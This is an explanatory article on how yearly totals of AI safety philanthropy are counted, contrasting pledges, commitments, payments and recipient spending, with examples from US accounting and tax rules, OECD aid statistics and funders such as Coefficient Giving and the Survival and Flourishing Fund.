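# Commitments and Payments in Yearly Totals of AI Safety Funding

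## What does a yearly total of AI safety funding count?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest through grants to non-profit laboratories, university groups, policy institutes, training programmes and individual researchers. A handful of people compile the yearly totals from grant lists, announcements and funders' statements, which often give different dates for the same money.

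Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) says its work in the field began in 2015. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019, mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. Other funders are newer or have grown quickly. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250m in 2026, according to an estimate in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, plans to reach about $100m in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed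 over $60m in 2025.

### The people who add it up

An early count, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017), put spending at $1.75m in 2014, $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016, with a very loose forecast of $10.5m for 2017. (Later overviews quote about $9m for 2017 instead.) The author tried to count money when the work took place, not when a funder announced a grant. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded a batch of research grants in 2015, but the estimate put none of that money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because university offices take months to release funds. The estimate also included safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at roughly $300,000 each. These early figures are therefore not purely philanthropic, and comparing them with a later total of grants would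 mix a change in scope with a change over time.

The next figure that people still cite is $40m for 2019. It comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The author made the estimate in early 2020 and published it in August 2021. For Open Philanthropy, the largest source, he averaged the grants of 2017 to 2019, because they were uneven from year to year and often ran for three years or more. He then added a share of the $30m a year that he guessed smaller donors gave to long-term causes and movement-building. The "2019" figure is therefore mostly a three-year average of awards.

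Stephen McAleese posted an overview of AI safety funding in 2023 and updated it in January 2025 with 2024 grants. He used the funders' own databases and counted each multi-year grant in full. For 2023, his totals were about $46m from Open Philanthropy and about $30m from SFF.

Since the summer of 2026, the most current source has been the bulletin from Manifund, a platform where projects publicly seek donations. The bulletin lists funders row by row, without a total. The rows of the November 1 edition add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn expected for 2026, though Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows, for example when one funder gives to another.

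The older figures are still useful for their methods, but not as a guide to the size of the field today. Coefficient Giving committed $352m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is almost nine times what 80,000 Hours estimated for all funders in 2019. The four efforts also don't form one series, because each uses a different method to assign money to years.

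### The stages a dollar passes through

A *pledge* is a public statement that a donor will give money, made before anyone has approved particular grants. The AI company Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nobody can yet say which organisations will receive that money, in which years, or how much of it will go to AI safety. Smaller pledges can be nearly as vague. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50m over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund, which averages between about €7m a year over seven years and about €17m a year over three.

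A *commitment*, or award, is a funder's approval of a specific grant to a specific recipient, usually for its full multi-year amount. For example, Coefficient Giving recently approved a three-year, $68m renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. A *disbursement*, or payment, is the transfer of money from funder to recipient, in one sum or in instalments. *Recipient spending* is the recipient's use of the money on salaries, computing and other costs. Spending can lag behind payments when an organisation cannot hire as fast as it raises money. In 2017, after several new research centres had won large grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism expected slow hiring to hold back spending.

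Funders say that they have "given", "directed", "deployed", "moved" or "mobilized" money, which doesn't make clear whether it has been pledged, awarded or paid. "Committed" can mean either a pledge, as with Beckers's €50m, or an award. Manifund's column of expected 2026 donations therefore combines different kinds of amounts. Coefficient Giving's entry is the amount it is on track to commit, SFF's is based on the grants recommended in its main round, and the entry for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the most it plans to give.

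Commitments can be much larger than payments. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815m across all its programmes, approved grant agreements worth over $750m, and disbursed nearly $200m, according to a report in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. Each figure is a fair answer to how much the Foundation had given, and the largest is about four times the smallest.

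### One grant, followed through

A hypothetical funder approves a three-year, $12m grant in October 2024 and publishes it in March 2025. It pays $4m each January from 2025 to 2027, and the recipient spends the money evenly over those three years.

At the end of 2024 the recipient has a promise of $12m but no cash. The first $4m arrives in January 2025. In March the funder lists the grant on its website, making it public for the first time. By the end of 2025 the recipient has spent $4m, and the funder still owes $8m. The last payment arrives in January 2027, and the money runs out that December.

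| What the compiler counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, in the year of approval | $12m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $12m |
| Commitment, in the year of publication | $0 | $12m | $0 | $0 | $12m |
| Disbursement | $0 | $4m | $4m | $4m | $12m |
| Recipient spending | $0 | $4m | $4m | $4m | $12m |

The top row is *award-year counting*, which counts the whole grant in the year it is approved. A compiler who knows only the award and the grant's dates can approximate the bottom row by *spreading*, which divides the amount among the years it is meant to support. Every row adds up to $12m, so as long as the funder pays in full, the choice of basis affects which years the money is counted in but not the overall total. It can greatly change the total for a single year, however. Depending on the basis, this grant adds $12m or nothing to the 2024 total, and both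 commitment rows show zero in 2026, when the grant is paying for a full year of work.

The yearly totals for disbursement and spending match here only because the payments fall in January. At the end of January 2025, the funder has paid $4m but the recipient has spent about $330,000. If the finance office sends each instalment a few weeks earlier, in late December, the disbursement row becomes $4m, $4m, $4m and $0, even though the work hasn't changed.

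The table has no row for pledges. Suppose the donor had announced in 2023 that $100m would go to AI safety, and this grant later came out of that money. A compiler who counts pledges would count the $12m in 2023, along with $88m for grants that nobody had yet designed. If they also counted the award in 2024, they would count the $12m twice.

### Publication runs on its own clock

A funder can publish a grant before the first payment, halfway through the payments, or after the recipient has spent everything. The timing doesn't affect what the recipient can do, but it does affect which grants a compiler can find. Someone who uses the public list in January 2025 to total 2024 grants by award year will miss the invented grant. Repeating the count in April 2025 will add $12m to the 2024 total, because the grant will have been published by then. A compiler who dates grants by their announcement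 will instead put the whole amount in 2025, although the funder may have approved nothing that year.

Yearly totals can miss large real grants in the same way. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Manifund points out that this grant, the funder's largest ever for AI safety, was still not in its public database on November 1. Accounting rules determine when a promised grant becomes an expense in a funder's books, which can be yet another date.

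### Choosing a basis

Commitments are the right basis for asking what funders intend now, because they record decisions and change soon after a funder changes its mind. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects more than $1bn in 2026. The person who leads this grantmaking attributes the rise partly to a belief that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and partly to faster approvals and bigger grants. The rise is good evidence about the funder's intentions but weak evidence about how much work laboratories are doing. A sixfold increase in commitments from 2024 to 2026 does not mean that laboratories will do six times as much work in 2026, since much of that year's total will pay for salaries and computing in 2027 and later.

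Disbursements are useful for measuring how much cash is reaching the field. An organisation can't meet this spring's payroll with an instalment due next January, however firm the promise. Disbursements are also useful for judging how exposed the field is to one funder's troubles, since money already in a recipient's account is much safer than money still to come.

A total meant to show how much work philanthropy is paying for has to be based on what recipients spend. Recipient spending is also the right basis for comparing funding with the number of researchers employed or the papers they produce, because the people and the money then belong to the same year. It is the hardest figure to get, since funders publish lists of grants but few recipients publish what they spent on AI safety in a given year. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to compile spending figures in 2017 for a field of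 about 50 organisations and had to guess at several budgets. Manifund's grant database, Trace, covers over 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. Asking each of them for its spending would be impractical, which is probably one reason why later compilers have relied on award lists.

Trace also shows how easily a large collection can mix bases. Manifund builds it from funders' grant lists, American non-profits' tax filings, recipients' disclosures and, for funders that report nothing, its own best guesses. Using all these sources is a sensible way to find as many grants as possible, but they may record the same grant differently. A funder's list may record our invented grant as $12m in 2024, while the recipient's disclosure shows $4m received in 2025. A compiler has to recognise these as one grant before adding up the total.

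### Cumulative totals and yearly flows

Some of the largest published figures are cumulative totals, which add up everything since a starting date, whereas a yearly flow covers only one year. Trace's headline figure of $2.8bn, for example, goes back to 2003. SFF has organised about $216m in gifts and grants since it began, but its yearly flow was $41m in 2024, $35m in 2025 and $64m in 2026. Its cumulative total rose in 2025 even though its yearly giving fell, because any new giving adds to a cumulative total.

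Subtracting one cumulative total from a later one gives a flow, provided that both were up to date. The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published in the summer, used this method for Longview. The running total on Longview's website had risen from $89m at the end of 2025 to $266m in June 2026, and the *Bulletin* doubled this increase of $177m over about half a year to get an expected $350m for 2026. The November edition instead gives $200m, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, so neither number is a record of grants made.

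The subtraction may be unreliable. Longview says it directed over $60m in 2025. If its running total was $89m at the end of that year, it directed less than $29m from its founding in 2018 through 2024. That is possible, but low enough to suggest that the website's total was out of date, in which case part of the $177m came from earlier grants that were added to the total late.

Doubling a half-year figure adds another risk, because funders do not give evenly through the year. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a tally across all the causes that effective altruists support, estimated the year's grants from GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, by doubling its total to the end of June. A reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350m that year, about $155m more than the estimate. After adding this and other data, the author withdrew his tentative conclusion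 that funding was in decline.

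## How do accountants and statisticians date a multi-year grant?

Multi-year grants are common well beyond AI safety. Two-thirds of the large American foundations surveyed by Candid, a non-profit that collects data on philanthropy, made at least one in fiscal year 2022 (Sato, *Where do foundations stand on multiyear funding*, 2025). Accountants, tax officials and aid statisticians use different rules to decide which year such a grant belongs to, because they want to know different things: what a foundation owes, what it has paid out, or what a government intends to do next. Anyone compiling AI safety totals adopts one of these rules with each number they copy from an audited account, a tax return or a grants database.

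### When a promise becomes an expense

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the accounting rules for American companies and non-profits. Its main rules for gifts are ASC 958-605 for recipients and ASC 720-25 for donors. The donor's terms determine when the recipient records revenue and when the donor records an expense, according to ASAE's *How New Guidance Affects Accounting for Contributions and Grants*. The timing depends mostly on whether the grant is conditional. A *conditional grant* sets a barrier that the recipient must overcome, such as a hiring target or a sum to raise from other donors. It also lets the funder take the money back or stop paying if the recipient fails. A grant that lacks either feature is unconditional.

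*Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi-Year Grants* (Sullivan, Reale and Koenecke, 2026) compares two versions of a five-year, $500,000 grant to an education project. In the unconditional version, the foundation records the whole $500,000 as an expense in the year it makes the promise. It also records a debt to the recipient, which shrinks with each payment. In the conditional version, the project must enrol at least 200 students a year to receive further funding, and the foundation owes nothing more if the project falls short. The foundation therefore records the expense only as the project meets the target. With equal yearly instalments, the condition would move $400,000 out of the first year's accounts, although the amounts and dates of the payments would be the same if the project succeeded.

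A foundation can pay out cash before its accounts show a grant. If it pays before the recipient has met a condition of the grant, it records the payment as an advance that it might get back.

A payment schedule doesn't make a grant conditional, and neither does a restriction on how or when the recipient may use the money. A duty to send reports generally doesn't either, as Sullivan and colleagues point out. In the decision chart in KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants* (2018), a condition delays revenue, while a restriction only affects the category in which the recipient reports it. An unconditional promise made in 2025 to pay for salaries in 2027 is therefore revenue in 2025.

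The current test for a condition dates from a 2018 update, ASU 2018-08. FASB issued it partly to clarify when a transfer of money is a gift and when it is a purchase, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB clarifies accounting for grants and contributions* (2018). The update also changed when recipients can record conditional promises, which matters more for yearly totals. Previously, a recipient could record a conditional promise immediately if there was only a remote chance that it would miss the condition. Now it must wait until it has met the condition, however likely it is to do so, according to Clark Schaefer Hackett's *Improved Guidance for Not-for-Profit Grant and Contribution Accounting*. For recipients, the change took effect in financial years beginning after December 15, 2018. A non-profit with easily met conditions could therefore report less revenue in 2019 than under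 the old rule, even if its funders had promised and paid the same amounts.

Accountants also discount payments due more than a year ahead, because a dollar in four years is worth less than a dollar today. At an illustrative rate of 5%, they record a $100,000 instalment due in four years at about $82,000 and add the other $18,000 gradually as the payment date approaches. If the foundation in the example pays its first $100,000 immediately and the rest at yearly intervals, they record the unconditional $500,000 grant at about $455,000. An audited account and a funder's website can therefore show different amounts for the same grant and both be correct.

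### Steady work, uneven accounts

The recipient of an unconditional grant books all of it at the start, so its accounts can swing sharply while its staff do the same work every year. Suppose a laboratory spends $500,000 a year and receives $200,000 a year from other donors. In January 2025 a foundation promises it $900,000, payable in three equal instalments in 2025, 2026 and 2027. Leaving out the discount, the laboratory's accounts look like this:

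| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the three-year grant | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Revenue from other donors | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Spending | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Surplus or deficit | +$600,000 | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |

The laboratory breaks even over the three years and receives enough cash each year to cover its costs, but it still reports deficits two years in a row. An executive director whose board was worried by this pattern wrote to the advice site Nonprofit Accounting Basics. The site's reply, *How Can I Explain the Bottom-Line Budget Impact of Multi-Year Grants?* (2021), explains that a three-year grant can affect five financial years. For example, the funder approves it in year one, the recipient starts using it halfway through year two, and the money runs out halfway through year five.

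The site suggests two temporary budget lines that move revenue from the year of the promise to the years of use. Accounting rules don't allow these lines, so the site advises directors to show their boards the budget both with and without them. The adjusted budget spreads the grant over several years, which the recipient can do better than an outsider because it knows its own plans.

Adding up recipients' revenue therefore gives a total close to award-year counting, although it looks like a record of money received. If the $12m grant in the previous section were unconditional, its recipient would book nearly all of it as revenue in 2024, before any cash arrived. The same accounts also show spending, but anyone totaling only philanthropic spending would have to subtract what was funded by fees or government contracts.

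### What the tax returns record

American private foundations, which don't have the broad public support of public charities, file Form 990-PF with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. Public charities generally file Form 990. The two forms can give very different dates for the same grant.

On Form 990-PF, one column shows the expenses recorded in the foundation's books, which may include grants promised but not yet paid. Another shows charitable disbursements, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) require these to be reported on a cash basis, whatever method the foundation uses in its books. This is because most private foundations must distribute a minimum amount or pay a tax on the shortfall, and the total of the cash column is the starting point for checking whether they have distributed enough.

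As an exception to the cash rule, a foundation can set money aside for a specific project and count it towards the minimum straight away, even if it pays the money out years later. The disbursement column then leaves out the later payments so that the money isn't counted twice.

The form also has two lists of individual grants. One contains everything the foundation paid during the year, including instalments on older grants. The other contains grants that it approved during the year but had not yet paid by the end of it. That second list leaves out unpaid balances from earlier years, so it is not a full account of what the foundation owes. The laboratory's $900,000 grant would appear as follows, again without the discount:

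| Where the grant appears | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990-PF, paid during the year | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Form 990-PF, approved for future payment | $600,000 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Form 990, if a public charity using accrual accounting made the grant | $900,000 | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |

Adding the two Form 990-PF lists for 2025 gives the correct award of $900,000. Adding them for all three years gives $1.5m, because $600,000 appears first as approved and then again as paid. For a foundation with many grants, the sum is wrong even for a single year, because the list of payments includes instalments on grants from earlier years. To total that year's awards, a compiler has to find and remove those instalments, usually by comparing the return with earlier ones. The list of payments is much easier to use as a record of disbursements.

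The last row of the table applies to a public charity that uses *accrual accounting*, which records obligations when they arise instead of when money moves. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) tells a charity that follows the FASB rules to report the present value of a multi-year grant in the year it makes the grant, then add the small increases in that value. The draft *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026) keeps this rule. The recipient's own Form 990 can show the same pattern, because the IRS generally accepts revenue figures that follow the FASB rules, though it doesn't require them. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* says that a charity reports grants to foreign organisations using the same cash or accrual method as in the rest of its return.

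A total that takes some funders from Form 990-PF and others from Form 990 can therefore mix payments with awards. It can also rise even if a donor approves the same amount every year. For example, if a donor who makes three-year grants moves from a private foundation to a public charity, new grants may appear in full in their first year while the foundation is still paying instalments on old ones.

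Labels don't always show whether a figure counts payments or commitments. Some tables in the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats* have a line for contributions, gifts and grants "paid" that comes from foundations' books, so it may include money that foundations using accrual accounting have promised but not yet paid.

### Two series for foreign aid

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has collected statistics on government aid since the early 1960s. It publishes both commitments and disbursements. Its project database covers commitments from 1995 and disbursements from 2002, with less complete data for earlier years, according to the OECD's *ODA* (2024).

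The OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026) sets the rules for dating each series. A commitment is a firm written obligation to provide a specified amount on specified terms, backed by the necessary funds. Its date is the day the parties sign the agreement, or the day the recipient otherwise learns of the obligation. The whole amount is counted in that year, even if the project runs for several. This is award-year counting with a stricter standard for inclusion than many philanthropic totals use. A minister's speech or a funder's target for the year wouldn't qualify as a commitment.

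A disbursement occurs when the donor puts resources at the recipient's disposal. It can be hard to date because a transfer has several stages. For goods, the possible dates include the day the donor buys them and the day ownership passes to the recipient. The OECD prefers the latter. All figures follow the calendar year because donors' financial years differ.

Under OECD rules, a donor that cancels part of an earlier commitment may subtract the amount from the current year's total, but only as a lump sum that doesn't name the country or sector. The OECD chose this rule to avoid puzzling negative figures for particular places. When a funder withdraws an AI safety grant, anyone compiling yearly totals must also decide which year to reduce. Reducing the original year means revising old totals, while reducing the current year understates new commitments.

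The OECD warns against comparing a year's disbursements directly with the same year's commitments, since many payments stem from agreements signed years earlier. If a donor's payments are half as large as its new commitments, the gap may reflect fast-growing commitments rather than broken promises.

#### How the two series are related

Commitments usually vary more from year to year than disbursements, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a donor pays every commitment in three equal yearly instalments, starting in the year it signs. If C is the amount committed in a year and D the amount disbursed, then in year t:

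D(t) = [C(t) + C(t−1) + C(t−2)] / 3

Disbursements are then a three-year moving average of commitments. If commitments vary independently from year to year with the same spread, the standard deviation of disbursements is 1/√3, or about 58%, of that of commitments. With five-year grants it is about 45%. The OECD sometimes uses moving averages to smooth commitment figures. Real payments can be less regular than the model, especially if several projects are delayed in one year and catch up in the next.

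The same model explains why commitments help predict payments. By the end of a year, the donor has already signed the agreements behind two of the three terms in next year's sum. Only the instalments on next year's new commitments are unknown.

Statisticians use this relationship in practice. PARIS21, a partnership that supports statistics in developing countries, tracks aid for statistics, but the OECD's project data arrive about 12 months late. PARIS21's *Monitoring funding to statistics with reduced reporting lag* therefore describes using commitments to estimate the current year's disbursements. It supports this method by citing Hudson's research on OECD data, which found that commitments had a statistically significant effect on disbursements five years later. Under the three-instalment model, there would be no such effect after five years, so Hudson's result suggests that many aid projects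 run longer or pay late. But a significant effect doesn't show how accurate a forecast for any one year would be. Applying the method to AI safety would also require payment records from AI safety funders, because philanthropic grants may be shorter than aid projects or follow a different payment schedule.

#### Research grants from the US government

The US federal government also distinguishes *obligations*, which are legally binding commitments to pay, from *outlays*, which are the payments themselves. Obligations for similar research can still fall in different years, depending on the type of grant. With a standard grant, the National Science Foundation (NSF) obligates the full amount at the start. With a continuing grant, it obligates money for an initial period, often a year, and says that it intends to add more later if funds are available and the work goes well. A five-year, $1m project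 could therefore add $1m to obligations in its first year as a standard grant, or about $200,000 a year as a continuing grant. If NSF replaced continuing grants with standard ones, its obligations for new projects would jump, although the researchers would be doing no more work.

### The case for each convention

Private funders can create the same effect. One foundation might promise a laboratory $900,000 over three years, while another gives it $300,000 and renews the grant twice. The laboratory may do the same work in both cases, but counting by award year shows a spike for the first foundation and a flat line for the second. Commitments are better for studying intent. The OECD generally uses them for statistics on donors' policy objectives because it considers a donor's purpose easiest to judge when the donor designs the project.

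Payments are easier to verify than commitments, because money leaves an account on a particular day, and they exclude promises that funders never keep. But they are slow to reflect a change in funding. The OECD notes that an increase in aid allocations shows up in disbursements only after a few years. A yearly total based on payments alone could miss most of a sudden expansion while it was happening.

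Auditors check accrual accounts, which also leave out conditional money that the recipient hasn't yet earned. But the date of a grant in these accounts depends on the legal wording of its agreement, which outsiders rarely see. For unconditional grants, accrual accounts also have the same spikes as award-year counting. That suits their purpose, since a foundation that has promised $900,000 owes the money whether the recipient plans to use it in one year or three.

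Publishing both commitments and disbursements lets readers tell a fall in new decisions from a delay in payment. If commitments drop while disbursements stay steady, the donor is still paying out earlier grants, and payments will probably fall later. If only disbursements drop, the more likely causes are late projects, unmet conditions or a shift to longer grants. The OECD can also check whether a particular commitment has been paid, because each project has an identifier that links payments to the original commitment. Without such links, a compiler can still publish both totals but can't easily make that check.

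Keeping separate series for commitments and disbursements doesn't prevent every mix-up. Historical totals in the OECD's summary tables and its project database don't always match, and one possible reason is that some entries are commitments in the tables but disbursements in the database.

### Databases that give a grant's length

Philanthropy has no equivalent of the OECD's reporting system. Candid's database comes closest in size, with more than 30 million grants and other transactions, including pledges (Koob and Clerkin 2023, *Pop the champagne*). It combines several kinds of source, and if a funder supplies a complete list of its own grants, that list replaces the data from its tax returns (Candid, *Grants data fact sheet*). This usually gives users better descriptions, but it can also change what the figures measure, because a foundation's tax return may have supplied payments for one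 year while its own list supplies awards for the next.

Candid needs the names of the funder and recipient, a location, a financial year and an amount to enter a grant. A record with only these details doesn't show how long the money is meant to last, or whether the amount is an award or a payment. Someone compiling yearly totals could count the amount in the stated year but would have to guess how to spread it across years.

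Some foundations, including three that have made grants to Candid itself, publish more details that help date a grant. The Packard Foundation's *Candid* page gives each grant's year, amount and length in months. It lists a 12-month, $180,000 grant from 2025, partly for a membership renewal covering 2025–26. So even a one-year grant can support work in two calendar years, and a compiler who has only the year and the length doesn't know where to divide it.

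An exact award date narrows the uncertainty about how much of a grant belongs to each year. The Hewlett Foundation's *For Support Of The Foundation Funding For U.S. Democracy Website And Database* lists a $130,000 grant awarded on February 23, 2022, for 24 months. If the term began that day, spreading the grant evenly puts about $55,600 in 2022, $65,000 in 2023 and $9,400 in 2024. If it began a few months later, some of the money would move from 2022 to 2024.

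The Ford Foundation's *Candid* page removes this guesswork by listing the approval, start and end dates separately. Ford approved $600,000 in January 2026 to cover that month through December 2027. A compiler can count all $600,000 in 2026 to measure Ford's decisions, or $300,000 in each year to approximate when the funded work happens. Payment dates would still be useful for measuring the cash paid each year.

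## At what stage do the main AI safety funders record their grants?

Coefficient Giving's public database lists one date for each grant, while the Ford Foundation lists three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations, and some of the recommended money depends on donations that recipients still have to raise. Smaller funds publish the amounts they have paid out, raised, or persuaded others to give. Adding these figures together therefore combines amounts from different stages of the grant process.

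### From approval to listing at Coefficient Giving

An investigator at Coefficient Giving typically spends one to three months looking into a possible grant, or four to six months if it is complex or runs for several years. After that, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grant goes through four steps:

1. Senior staff read the investigator's written case and decide whether to give *conditional approval*, often within a week or two.
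2. The grants team collects the recipient's details and formally recommends the grant to a funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.
3. The partner carries out legal checks and decides whether to give *formal approval*.
4. The partner pays the recipient.

The recipient has no legal guarantee of the money until the partner gives formal approval, but in practice the decision is nearly final much earlier, at conditional approval. Over 99.5% of the grants that received conditional approval were later funded, and in most of the other cases the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. A compiler who counted grants at conditional approval would therefore include very few that were never made.

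A grant can still be approved in one year and paid in the next. Coefficient Giving's median wait between approval and payment in 2024 was 22 days for American non-profits and for individuals, 40 days for non-profits abroad, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities abroad. These figures are only a rough guide, because Coefficient Giving says in one place that the wait starts at conditional approval and in another that it starts at formal approval. At those medians, an American non-profit would need approval by about December 9 to receive its money in the same year, and a foreign university by about October 16. Grants with several payments can take longer to arrange, and their later instalments may arrive years after the first.

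Coefficient Giving prefers recipients not to talk about a grant until it has paid them, and then emails them to confirm that the grant is public. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the database entry typically appears within a few months of the grant, though the funder sometimes waits for the recipient's own announcement and leaves out a few sensitive grants. Outsiders therefore tend to learn of a grant after the first payment, but they see the full amount awarded.

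### What the database leaves out

In 2025, Open Philanthropy's online grant list had five fields: grant title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. An older download, DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has the same five. Neither has a field for the grant term.

The recorded date is most likely the award date. Good Ventures' own grant list, which includes grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, has a column labeled "Date of Award" that gives only the month and year. But "award" could refer to the staff's conditional approval, the partner's formal approval or the signing of the agreement. These can be weeks apart, so the choice can change which year a grant is counted in if it was made near the end of a year.

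*Historical EA funding data*, a tally from 2022, put global health funding in 2021 at about $400m, although GiveWell had reported directing over $500m, including money from Open Philanthropy. The figures differed partly because GiveWell's reporting year continued through January 2022. The compiler suspected that Open Philanthropy had also firmly committed some money in 2021 but paid it, or added it to the database, months later, and was still trying to confirm this at the time of posting.

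The recorded amount is the full award, even when the grant runs for several years. A copy of the funder's records in Longterm Wiki (2026), a third-party database, lists a grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, dated September 2025. The field for the grant's period is blank, but according to the description the money is for three years, or about $9.6m a year if spread evenly. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants also has $4,132,488 for Epoch AI with no term, although the grant covers two years according to its description in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*. A compiler who downloads only the columns cannot tell either grant from a one-year grant of the same size.

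Some grant descriptions state the grant's term. One from Open Philanthropy, for example, gives a term of two years for a $212,510 grant to support AI Risk Explorer, a website about AI risk scenarios. But many descriptions don't mention a term, and newer grants may have no description. Coefficient Giving wrote summaries for most grants only from 2012 through mid-2025, though the FAR.AI entry from September 2025 has one. For recent grants, a compiler may have to look for an announcement instead. For instance, Coefficient Giving said in a post about its expansion that it was giving Redwood Research more than $70m over two years, but as of November 1 Manifund could not find that grant in the database.

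The exact dates are in the award documents, which outsiders rarely see. Coefficient Giving tells recipients that a grant normally starts when the last party signs. Most awards also have a termination date, by which the recipient must finish the work and spend or "formally commit" the money. A signed purchase order counts as a commitment, even if the recipient hasn't yet paid the bill. Recipients can ask for more time, and those whose awards have no termination date can continue until the money runs out. So even someone with the documents could only estimate when the money was spent.

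Amounts can also change after publication. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded a grant to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains people in engineering skills for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy (2025) originally listed £817,200, or about $1,000,000. The later version, Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), lists £845,790, or about $1,037,061, with a note that the amount changed in May. The total for January could therefore differ between data downloaded in April and in June. The increase was only 3.5% in pounds, but the revised entry still has a single date. If the funder edited an entry in the same way after agreeing to a large top-up a year later, the extra money would appear in the year of the original award.

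Some entries have no amount. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity but left the amount blank, so a spreadsheet total would count it as zero.

### Recommendations at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates its funding by round. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how valuable more money would be to each applicant. Software turned their estimates into proposed amounts, and Jaan Tallinn, the only funder that year, could make final adjustments. The resulting recommendations are therefore close to commitments, but SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some may not become grants if they are too difficult or time-consuming to arrange.

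Applicants can also receive a *Speculation Grant*, a faster grant from one of about 40 people who each have a budget for this purpose. By the time SFF announced the round's results, it had already paid out some of the money this way:

| Part of the 2025 round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended, awaiting distribution | $18.42m |
| Matching pledges, payable if recipients raise outside money | $8.83m |
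| Speculation Grants already paid | $6.15m |
| Speculation Grants in the form of matching pledges | $0.88m |
| Speculation Grants awarded but not yet paid | $0.05m |
| **Total recommended** | **$34.33m** |
| Speculation Grants paid in excess of the final recommendation | $0.59m |
| **Total SFF expected to distribute** | **$34.92m** |

Recipients had received about 18% of the recommended total when SFF announced it. Another 28% depended on matching donations. For METR, which tests what AI models can do, the $548,000 recommendation consisted of a $120,000 Speculation Grant it had already received and $428,000 that depended on matching donations.

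Some matching pledges were harder to collect than others because recipients chose their own rates. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents for each dollar it raised from other donors, so it had to raise about $2.8m to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three dollars for each dollar raised and needed only $90,000 to collect $270,000. The deadlines for raising the donations ran from December 31, 2025 to September 30, 2026. About $6.95m of the $8.83m had deadlines in 2026, so part of the 2025 total may not have reached recipients until that year. Under the American accounting rules for conditional grants, a recipient would not count this money as revenue until it had raised the donations.

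Adding up the individual grants can also count the Speculation Grants twice. SFF's recommendation for each organisation already includes its Speculation Grant, unless the Speculation Grant was larger, in which case it replaces the recommendation. The Secure AI Project, for example, had a recommendation of $383,000 and a Speculation Grant of $520,000, so it was due $520,000 rather than the sum of the two, $903,000. The $0.59m in the table comes from cases like this.

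SFF's homepage gives a 2025 total of $35m, slightly closer to the $34.92m SFF expected to distribute than to the $34.33m it recommended. Neither of these last two figures is a record of payments made in 2025.

### Money paid out, directed or raised

The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It recorded payouts, which are closer to disbursements than SFF's recommendations are, but two versions of its records disagree. Manifund compared them and found 700 grants worth $30.6m in the public database and 823 grants worth $35.5m in a payout chart. The two match exactly for 2025, at 20 grants and $1,156,340, but for 2026 the database has $0.69m and the chart $1.52m. Checking the database against the chart for 2025 alone would therefore not reveal that it is missing more than half of the 2026 money.

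Longview Philanthropy reports money it has "directed". It mostly advises wealthy donors, who make grants on its recommendation, but it also runs its own funds. Directed money may therefore be a grant from one of its funds or from a donor it advises, and the grant may be at any stage from recommendation to payment. Longview has said that in 2025 it directed over $60m to AI safety and over $75m across all its causes. Comparing the AI safety figure for one year with the all-causes figure for the next would overstate the growth.

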